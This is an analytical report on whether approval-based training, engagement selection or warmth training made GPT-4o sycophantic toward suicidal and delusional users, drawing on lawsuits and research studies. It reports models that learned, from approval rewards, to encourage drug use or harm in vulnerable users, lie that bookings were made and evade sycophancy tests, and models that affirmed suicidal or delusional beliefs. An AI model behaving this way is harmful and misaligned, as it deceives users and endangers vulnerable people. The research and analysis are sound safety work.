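| 20 November 2024 | More natural and tailored writing, for paying users | He first mentions suicide in the last months of the year |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better at science and mathematics, more emojis | From a few dozen chats a day in January, his use grows |
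| 27 March 2025 | More intuitive and collaborative, better at grasping what users imply | His last 15 days, with about 300 chats a day in April |
| 25 April 2025 | Better use of memory, more proactive | None |

The November version went to paying users, so which model wrote the December replies depends on whether he was paying by then. OpenAI has also admitted that its release notes for the April update said too little about what had changed, and the same may be true of its earlier notes. But the table shows that the most disturbing replies of early April came from the 27 March version, if the family quotes them correctly.

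It is unclear whether OpenAI trained that version on approval, because its two posts suggest different answers. On 29 April, it described training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as part of how it normally shapes a model's behavior, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback in this update. That wording suggests the April update increased OpenAI's reliance on feedback it already used. On 2 May, however, OpenAI said the update "introduced" a reward signal from those clicks. The programmer Simon Willison, responding to that post on his blog, was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of data the company had collected for years. OpenAI may have used the clicks differently before, for instance to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, and made them a separate reward signal only in April.

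Other evidence suggests that users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o well before then. In August 2024, a month before Raine began using ChatGPT regularly, OpenAI launched an update that it struggled to describe beyond saying that users "tend to prefer" it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own queries and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. A reward built from these choices is an approval signal, just like one built from thumbs-up clicks, and the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts applies to it too. The Decoder doesn't date these comparisons or say which updates used them.

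This evidence makes it more likely than not that approval had some influence on the training of the versions Raine used, though how much is unknown. OpenAI's statement that the primary signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" implies that the influence was smaller before April. The sudden protests from users would also be hard to explain if HH had been no different from its predecessors.

However, OpenAI had only partly restrained the March version's sycophancy. During the uproar, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Those would be HH and the March version, which staff called GG. In March, Altman and other executives also began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody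 ever had, though it is unclear from the reporting whether the emails came before or after GG.

GG was popular with voters too, going straight to second place on LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena), as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. In the analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, voters on this website preferred validation even of mistaken moral claims. But GG had also improved at coding and following instructions, so agreeableness may not have contributed to its ranking.

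GG was also the version OpenAI restored. The company described its behavior as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI knew GG was sycophantic too, but didn't want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Between the rollback and the arrival of GPT-5 in August, the release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o, an instruction about when to generate images. Unless the company made other changes without listing them, the model that hundreds of millions of people used that summer was essentially the one Raine had been using when he died.

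According to VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it. He was worried about more skillful future models, but his point also applies to GG. Users caught HH in a weekend because it praised absurd ideas. They would be less likely to notice a model that agrees a little too readily with a sad teenager.

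OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for subscribers after they protested. One of them was Austin Gordon, aged 40, whose family sued in January 2026. According to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026), the transcripts in the lawsuit show Gordon telling the restored model that he felt he had "lost something" with GPT-5, and the model replying that GPT-5 didn't love him the way it did. He later killed himself. If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o encouraged a vulnerable man to see it as special months after OpenAI withdrew the update that the company blamed for sycophancy.

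Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with stopping him from attempting suicide one April night, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) reported that he cried at the news that OpenAI would scrap the model. The model was available from May 2024 to February 2026, so that night must have been in April 2025, and the version must have been GG or HH. His account is as selective as the lawsuits are, since people whom a chatbot talks out of suicide survive to credit it. But it means that a version OpenAI considered too sycophantic could still argue with a suicidal man and, by his account, persuade him.

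## What experiments show about training on approval, retention and warmth

Some researchers have trained their own models to test the effect of the approval signal alone, which OpenAI's withdrawn update could not show. Others have tested selection for retention or training for warmth. Very little of this work involved suicidal users, so most of it applies to the replies in the lawsuits only by analogy, though the analogy is sometimes close.

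### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In their main experiments, they trained it only on users' approval. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they used language models to simulate the users. In most settings, another copy of the same Llama model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

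In each round of training, the model talked with a batch of users. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then changed the model's parameters to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO works with ratings of single replies and doesn't require comparisons between two, so it suits the clicks that chatbot companies collect. The updated model then talked with new users, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

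In the therapy-style setting, simulated users describe a problem and how much they want to give in to it. The 12 themes include drinking, gambling, violence and social isolation, but not suicide or self-harm. At first the researchers made every user like encouragement. The model initially gave sensible advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to give in. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was considering selling medicines from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her it was proud of her.

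The other settings produced similar results. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell customers that it had booked their tickets. In a setting about risky decisions, such as neglecting medication, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their therapy experiment was unrealistic, because most people who ask for help with an addiction don't want a chatbot to encourage it. They ran it again with mixed groups, in which most users rewarded good advice. A minority, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else.

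One test of a model trained with a 10 percent minority used two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in two lines about his character, which described him as dependent in one and independent in the other. The model told the dependent version to take the drug and helped the independent version look for another way to get through the week.

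The model also learned to treat two groups of users differently when the only difference was that one liked red and the other blue, and it learned this faster than it had from cues about gullibility. When the researchers made the opening messages identical and removed every cue, the model used the rest of the conversation to tell which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of its conversations with users who would reward them, and in 20 percent of the rest.

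This result makes it harder to treat user steering as a rival to the engagement explanation. Before the training, the model gave good advice in response to the same words that later drew harmful replies. Training on approval taught the model which users to go along with, so its transcripts would show some users' own words drawing out harmful replies while other users got good ones.

### Why twenty users in a thousand are enough

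It may seem odd that 2 percent of users could have this effect, since the other 98 percent were rewarding good behavior. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help, and that all of them would rate a sound reply at 0.5 out of 1. Twenty would rate a harmful reply at 1.0, and the other 980 would rate it at 0.1. The chatbot's average rating then depends on who gets which reply:

Sound replies for everyone: 0.50

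Harmful replies for everyone: (980 × 0.1 + 20 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.118

Harmful replies for the 20 only: (980 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.51

The policy that earns the most approval harms only the 20 users. The company's dashboard would show a small improvement, from 0.50 to 0.51. The other 980 users would have no reason to complain, because the replies they receive would not change.

The size of the group determines how far the average moves, but not which reply earns more from a given user. For each of the 20, the harmful reply scores twice as much as the sound one. What protects them is the chatbot's uncertainty about who they are. If the conversation so far implies a probability q that the user is one of the 20, the harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

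1.0q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.5,

which means when q is above about 44 percent. At the start of a chat q is only 2 percent, so the sound reply wins. After a user has written that the chatbot is the only one who understands him, q may be a good deal higher. A long, confiding conversation or a memory full of personal details gives a model more to go on, so in this respect the features the Raines complain about could make targeting easier.

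The example assumes that training finds the best policy. It may not, because rare users supply few examples to learn from. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as they made the group smaller, but their simulated users were very consistent, and real people mostly don't click at all.

### Fixes that helped in some settings and not in others

The researchers tried two remedies. The first continued safety training by mixing examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when the examples were as much as three quarters of the training data.

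The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harm from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began talking customers out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

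Standard tests didn't reliably expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models the sycophancy tests from the 2023 study of paid raters by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Many of the models scored about the same as the original model, and the one that had learned to target 2 percent of users showed no difference. Extra safety training improved the scores without making the model much safer for the users it was harming.

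A general sycophancy test might well have caught OpenAI's April 2025 update, which flattered almost everyone, but it could easily miss a model that is agreeable only with people in despair. To detect such a model, a tester would have to write as someone in despair, at some length.

The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's good. In the restaurant owner's case, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy," although the training had never rewarded return visits. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the researchers had used what they call a very extreme prompt asking for the model's deepest reasons, and they caution that such text may not reflect how a model produces its answers.

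### Training on real users' hearts

Meta, like OpenAI, combined approval with other rewards in an experiment with its own chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured approval by the heart that people can leave on a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on the public.

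They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
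| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the conversations where emotional reliance is most likely. Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Safety got slightly worse in both trained versions, by about the same amount.

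The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users seldom like a refusal. Filtering such cases out of its training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. But they used the safety reward only on adversarial prompts and the heart reward only on prompts from ordinary users. An answer to a sad message from an ordinary user would therefore have received a heart score but no safety score. OpenAI's launch tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, had a similar gap.

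These results fit the engagement explanation, but the changes in the model's replies fit it less well. The model became more cheerful and began ending conversations. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes to users who had just started chatting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The Raines object that GPT-4o kept offering to continue, but a reward like Meta's would have discouraged those offers.

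Han and colleagues give an example of replies to an unhappy user. The version without the heart reward ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The version with it said that tough times are temporary and offered a list of places to find support, and the reward model scored this reply higher. This is a single example, and a heart from someone who feels better isn't the same as a thumbs-up from someone who feels understood. But it shows that an approval signal doesn't always reward agreement with despair, and can favor contradicting it and pointing to outside help. The replies it rewards depend on when people click and their mood at the time.

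### How people rate replies that agree with them

The engagement explanation begins with the claim that people reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed half of the chatbots to treat the participant's conduct as justified and the other half to treat it as unjustified.

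In a preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people who talked to the agreeable chatbot came away more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again for such questions 13 percent higher.

These effects are modest, and the comparison probably exaggerates them. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat people's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which is harsher than an honest friend would usually be. A good reply to someone in despair validates the feeling and then gently questions the conclusion. Neither chatbot did anything like that, so the experiment didn't test whether people would rate such a reply below simple agreement. The researchers also chose fairly minor disputes, to avoid distressing anyone.

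In a separate experiment in the preprint, participants read a reply that either sided with them or didn't, written in either a neutral style or the voice of a close friend. Agreement increased their wish to return by less when the reply was friendly. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is encouraging because it suggests that people may mind disagreement less when it comes from a warm chatbot.

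The agreeable replies in that experiment came from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had sided with four people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. That version came out around the time Adam Raine's parents say he first mentioned suicide. The researchers chose these disputes because GPT-4o had taken the wrong side, so the replies show that this version could be sycophantic in personal matters, but not how often it was.

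The best large-scale evidence on real users' clicks comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. The tool looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed their moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that others were persecuting them.

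In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe problem of this kind got more thumbs-up clicks than the baseline. Users therefore don't reliably give low ratings to replies that may harm them, and may even give them high ones. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues only observed this pattern and did not test what caused it. The problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, where people may click thumbs-up more often whatever the reply. People who want someone else to decide for them may also be pleased when a chatbot does.

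The same team tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher and didn't consistently discourage such replies. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on paid raters' judgments can produce sycophancy too.

### Selecting replies that bring people back

Training for retention is harder to study because it requires a product with many users and a willingness to publish. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had both. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues say they want to build chatbots that hold people's attention and bring them back.

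Their chatbot ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a second model scored them for how engaging they were likely to be, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. They didn't use the scores to change the chatbot's parameters. They trained the scoring model on the app's records. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press the button for a new one.

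Selecting replies this way can greatly change what users see without changing the chatbot's parameters. Suppose a chatbot writes a flattering reply 5 percent of the time, and the scoring model always gives flattering replies the highest score. With four candidates, the user gets flattery 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With 16 candidates, the user gets it 56 percent of the time.

Chai tested three scoring models against no scoring, each on a separate group of new users, and followed the users for 30 days.

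| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 percent of users had returned on day 30 without scoring, about 13 percent would have returned with the best version. The margin of error on the return figures is about 4.5 percentage points.

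The table shows that longer sessions don't always go with higher retention. The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and a version that barely lengthened them improved retention twice as much. The lawsuits against OpenAI often treat session length and retention as one goal. A company that wanted subscribers to renew might do better by avoiding replies they dislike than by prolonging their conversations. This is still worrying because someone in despair may dislike a reply that questions that despair.

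Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harm or agreeableness, so their scoring model may have picked replies that were funnier or better written. They also found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3 percent, so engagement depends partly on things unrelated to flattery. The paper is unfinished, with an "X" where some results should be. It shows that a company selected replies on engagement and that this raised retention substantially, but not how the selection changed the replies.

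Two of the later studies supply part of that link. Han and colleagues found that when new users gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For someone with an even chance of staying, that would raise the chance from 50 to 52 percent. This is a correlation, and people who like a product tend both to praise it and to keep using it. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so their experiments can show cause, but they recorded what people said they would do rather than whether they came back. Agreeable replies probably do bring people back somewhat more often, but none of these studies shows how much more.

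Meta's researchers warned that long-term signals such as retention are hard for a reward model to learn, and suggested exploring retention in future work. That difficulty may be one reason a company would use return visits to choose between finished versions, as OpenAI's employees described, rather than as a reward during training.

Williams and colleagues connect Chai's method with a death, citing March 2023 press coverage of a man whose widow said he had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's platform. They think the chatbot's replies in the published screenshots resemble those their own models learned to give, and that selection for engagement could have produced them. That is possible, but nobody has shown that one of Chai's scoring models chose the replies he received. There are also other possible explanations. Chai's published method has no safety stage, and a model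 trained on novels might continue a tragic conversation tragically without any reward for engagement.

### Training for warmth

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues with neutral and friendly replies also tested warmth on its own. Whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether the reply agreed with them did make a difference. This suggests that warmth might do little to distort people's judgment if a developer could add it without changing the substance of any answer.

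Training a model to sound warmer seems to affect the substance of its answers as well. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had answers rewritten in a warmer style. Each rewrite had to show empathy, acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance, and sound as if it were addressed to a trusted friend. It also had to keep every fact and all the core content of the original. The instructions didn't ask for agreement, and they ruled out flourishes such as emojis and chatty greetings. Models trained to be warm in this way still became less reliable and more sycophantic, as the paper's title states.

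The most likely reason is that warmth and agreement occur together in the text that models learn from. People who write warmly contradict their readers less than reviewers or teachers do, so training a model to write more warmly may also make it agree more. This conjecture would explain how a team that only wanted a friendlier assistant could end up with a sycophantic one.

The result matters for OpenAI because its written rules required the model both to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings and to avoid normalizing harmful behavior. A model trained on examples that follow both instructions may still follow the first more reliably than the second. However, the finding concerns reliability and sycophancy in general, and doesn't show that a warm model tells suicidal people that life is hopeless. Warmth could even make such replies less likely, since it includes reassurance.

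Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied something closer to friendship. They wanted one model that could seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly while keeping its other abilities. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations as it writes. If h is the model's internal state at some point and v is the vector, the altered state is

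h′ = h + λv

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by varying a setting, λ, that controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its warmest and most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold, formal and distant. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the model's writing stayed coherent. The researchers then ran two large randomized trials with different amounts of exposure to the chatbots, and they report that the effects on people depended on both the strength of the setting and repeated use.

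Those trials are about the chatbots' effects on people, but their method is also relevant to the dispute over steering. By changing one number, a developer can make the same model try to build a relationship with a user or stay distant, whatever the user says. The developer therefore sets the initial level of intimacy, though the user may still influence how intimate the conversation becomes.

### From these models to ChatGPT

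None of the approval or retention experiments trained a model and then tested it on suicidal messages. Cheng and colleagues came closest, but they tested models already on sale. They presented 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions to 11 models, with self-harm as one of 20 categories. Among the replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time on average. That figure covers actions ranging from forging signatures to cruelty and excludes the many replies that took no clear side, so it isn't an estimate of how often chatbots affirm a wish to die.

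Williams and colleagues told their simulated users to reward encouragement, so the experiment assumes without testing the first step of the engagement explanation, that suicidal people reward a chatbot for agreeing that life is hopeless. Some may, but others may click thumbs-down or be in no state to click anything. The experiment does provide good evidence that, if a few vulnerable users reward harmful replies, training on approval can teach a model to give them such replies.

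The mixture of rewards is a more important difference between these experiments and OpenAI's training than the size of the models. The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Meta's experiment used a model with 70 billion. A more capable model might resist better because its safety training is better, or it might identify vulnerable users more quickly. The main experiments by Williams and colleagues included nothing like OpenAI's primary reward signal or its safety training on suicide. Meta used a mixture of rewards, and its results were much milder.

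There is some evidence on whether a habit learned elsewhere would carry over to conversations about suicide. The models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved just as badly on themes kept out of training, and sometimes in quite different settings. One model trained only to give advice on risky decisions went on to lie about bookings, although its training had included no failed bookings. Similarly, a chatbot might never have received a thumbs-up in a conversation about suicide. But nobody had trained that model specifically to be honest about bookings, whereas developers do train their chatbots on how to respond to suicidal users.

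## Comparing models with the same user, and users with the same model

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT, but they can send the same messages to several chatbots, or send one chatbot the messages of several users. If steering alone explains why chatbots affirm despair, every model should respond to the same script in much the same way. If training alone explains it, a given model should treat all users alike, however dark or persistent their messages are. Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form, but both predictions are easy to check.

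### Two models, two users

Suppose researchers simulate two users who both feel hopeless. One, the neutral user, asks what might help. The other, the steering user, keeps concluding that life is pointless and turns down every suggestion. Each user has many conversations with a sycophantic model and many with another model, and the researchers count how often each model affirms each user's despair.

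| Conversations in which the model affirms despair | Neutral user | Steering user |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic model | 5% | 40% |
| Other model | 1% | 4% |

Both predictions are wrong, because training and steering both matter. With the steering user, the sycophantic model fails ten times as often as the other model. Each model also does worse with the steering user than with the neutral one.

Steering alone raises the failure rate from the 1 percent in the bottom row to 4 percent, and sycophantic training alone raises it to 5 percent. The sycophantic model would fail the steering user 8 percent of the time if the two effects added, and 20 percent of the time (1 percent × 4 × 5) if they multiplied. The table shows 40 percent, because the sycophantic model is also easier to steer.

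When causes multiply like this, neither has a fixed share of the blame. Of every 100 conversations between the steering user and the sycophantic model, 40 go wrong. Replacing the model would prevent 36 of those failures, or 90 percent. Replacing the user would prevent 35, or 87.5 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most of the failures need both causes, so removing either one prevents them. They would still exceed 100 under exact multiplication, at 80 and 75 percent. A company could therefore truthfully claim that most of the harmful replies depended on what the user wrote, and a bereaved family could truthfully claim that most of them depended on how the company trained the model.

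### Delusions: five models continue the same conversation

The most careful comparison of this kind is about delusions, and its results may not carry over to suicidal talk. A delusion is a false claim that a model can check against facts about the world, whereas despair is partly a judgment about one's own life. Developers also train models specifically for conversations about suicide.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. One researcher played "Lee," a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Lee talked with an early version of GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT app for 116 turns, about 30,000 tokens, and the chatbot went along with him. By the end, it had taken a name and claimed to be conscious.

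The researchers then gave this transcript to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added a new message from Lee. They repeated this with only the first 50 turns, and again with no history. They used twelve test messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full conversation, which produced 200 replies.

Coders with psychology training scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten features without knowing which model had written it. Four features made up a risk score: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. Four others, including challenging the delusion and pointing Lee to outside help, made up a safety score. One person scored most of the replies alone, but three people scored 40 of them, and their agreement was good.

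| Model | Mean risk (0–3) | Mean safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (OpenAI) | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Steering alone can't explain these differences, since every model received the same words from Lee and the same earlier replies. Training alone can't explain the results either, since GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116.

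GPT-5.2's risk score instead fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude's safety score also rose with 50 turns of history, from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation. Steering made both models worse by different amounts in the invented example, but in this study the same history made one model more dangerous and another more careful. How much Lee's words affected a model, and even in which direction, depended on the model.

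Grok's risk score was already 1.65 with no conversation history, and its increase as the conversation grew was not quite statistically significant.

The GPT-4o result is hard to reconcile with an engagement explanation that relies only on the 2025 updates described by OpenAI and its employees. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original release of May 2024, which predates those updates. It was the least warm of the five models and praised Lee only mildly, yet it readily accepted his delusion. The researchers think later updates may have made an existing weakness more harmful by adding warmth and flattery. That is plausible, but they tested only one version of GPT-4o. Sending the same conversation to each release would give better evidence of what the updates added.

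They also scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two scores didn't reliably rise and fall together. In several of the most damaging replies, the model offered no praise and continued as if Lee's premise were true. This is also sycophancy, but a tester looking for flattery would miss it.

The study has important limits. It generated only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, although results were largely consistent for the two combinations that the researchers repeated five times. It also tested how a model recovers from a bad conversation more than whether it would have let the conversation go bad. Claude and GPT-5.2 apologized for earlier replies they hadn't written, and they might have challenged Lee in the first ten turns. But the early GPT-5 did write those replies, months after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a newer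 OpenAI model was also susceptible.

The comparison also rests on a single role-played conversation. Other researchers have used more users, more models or both. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same scripted 30-message conversation, in which a simulated user moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. It sorts the models' behavior into four trajectories. If the user's steering alone determined how models respond, they would all be expected to follow the same one.

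A fixed script can't react to what the model writes, so *SimAI* (2026) had 42 simulated users respond to each model's own replies and scored the results using the framework from the study with Lee. Risk was highest for GPT-4o, lower for Gemini 3 Pro, and lowest for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o therefore doesn't depend on Lee or on replies that another model wrote for them, though simulated users may be easier or harder to lead than real ones.

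In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a far larger comparison. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations of about 20 messages each, about four for every pairing of user and model. Automated judges scored the conversations on 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

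GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of their conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was less likely than older models to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends. Models from Chinese developers did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

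Claude Opus 4 was in the worst group, which complicates the case against OpenAI, because OpenAI's thumbs-up signal can't have shaped a model made by Anthropic. Either several companies rewarded something similar, or ordinary training was enough to produce a model that goes along with delusions, as the research on paid raters suggests.

### Suicidal talk: better in the obvious cases

Transluce also found almost no instances in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and more replies that helped users connect with other people. The 69 to 82 percent figure measures reinforcement of delusions and mania, not endorsement of suicide. The published summary describes GPT-4o as significantly less safe than recent models but doesn't give its rate of endorsing suicide.

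The newer models' remaining failures mostly occurred when a user presented the subject as a task. They often helped with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about himself. In an interview for Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models aren't great at detecting this. Replies increasingly combined helpful and harmful material, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the text the user had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide the text alone.

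The New York and London researchers included only one message about suicide, after the full 116 turns. In it, Lee described death as a kind of transcendence. GPT-4o agreed and presented death as a beginning. Grok encouraged him, and affirmed the idea in four of five further attempts. Gemini urged him to stay alive, but argued from within the delusion, so its argument would fail if Lee decided it had misunderstood how the simulation worked. Claude took up his metaphor of metamorphosis and pointed out that in nature, metamorphosis continues a life rather than ending it.

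The first two replies clearly affirm the wish to die, and Claude's reply to the same words clearly doesn't. This is strong evidence against the claim that any capable model would have answered a user like Lee in the same way. But Lee's suicidal message grew out of an elaborate delusion, and Adam Raine's parents don't describe him as having one, so a model could mishandle one of these users and respond well to the other.

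*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that the firm Mpathic tested chatbots on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The ranking of models can therefore depend on whether a test rewards helpfulness as well as safety. A chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number might rarely do harm, but it would not respond to what the user said. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious signs.

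Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots. They found that even the 24 designed for mental health care fell short. But missing a warning sign is different from affirming despair, and a chatbot can do it without being sycophantic.

In May 2026, *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed*, from the newsletter Telos, reported a smaller test that ran the same five-turn role play ten times with each of 12 models. In the role play, the user begins to show real distress. Four models reliably stepped out of the role play, five stayed in it, and three varied from run to run. The ranking deserves little weight because it comes from a newsletter's own evaluation of a single scenario. The mixed results are more useful because they show that a single transcript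 can mislead, since neither the user's words nor the model's training had changed between runs. A model that fails 40 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of passing one trial, but only about a 0.6 percent chance of passing ten in a row.

### The same model with different users

Other comparisons keep the chatbots the same and vary the user. Researchers from several British and Australian institutions and Microsoft AI developed an auditing system called SIM-VAIL, described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions to make 30 simulated users. They then ran 810 conversations of up to 10 turns between these users and nine chatbots, which works out to three per pairing.

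Concerning behavior was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder; depression fell in between. Training alone would not produce this pattern, so users clearly influence the replies. But the differences are between users' conditions, and having psychosis is not misuse, so a chatbot can respond badly even to a user who makes no effort to steer it.

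A user's wording can also change a model's reply. In the delusion study, when a user declared his love with no earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the researchers added a few sentences of backstory to the message, including a name for the chatbot and a shared past, Grok declared its love in return. They tried these variations informally and did not score them. Someone speaking sincerely about a delusion could have the same effect without intending to. Grok's written reasoning sometimes described such users as role-playing, but it never checked whether they were.

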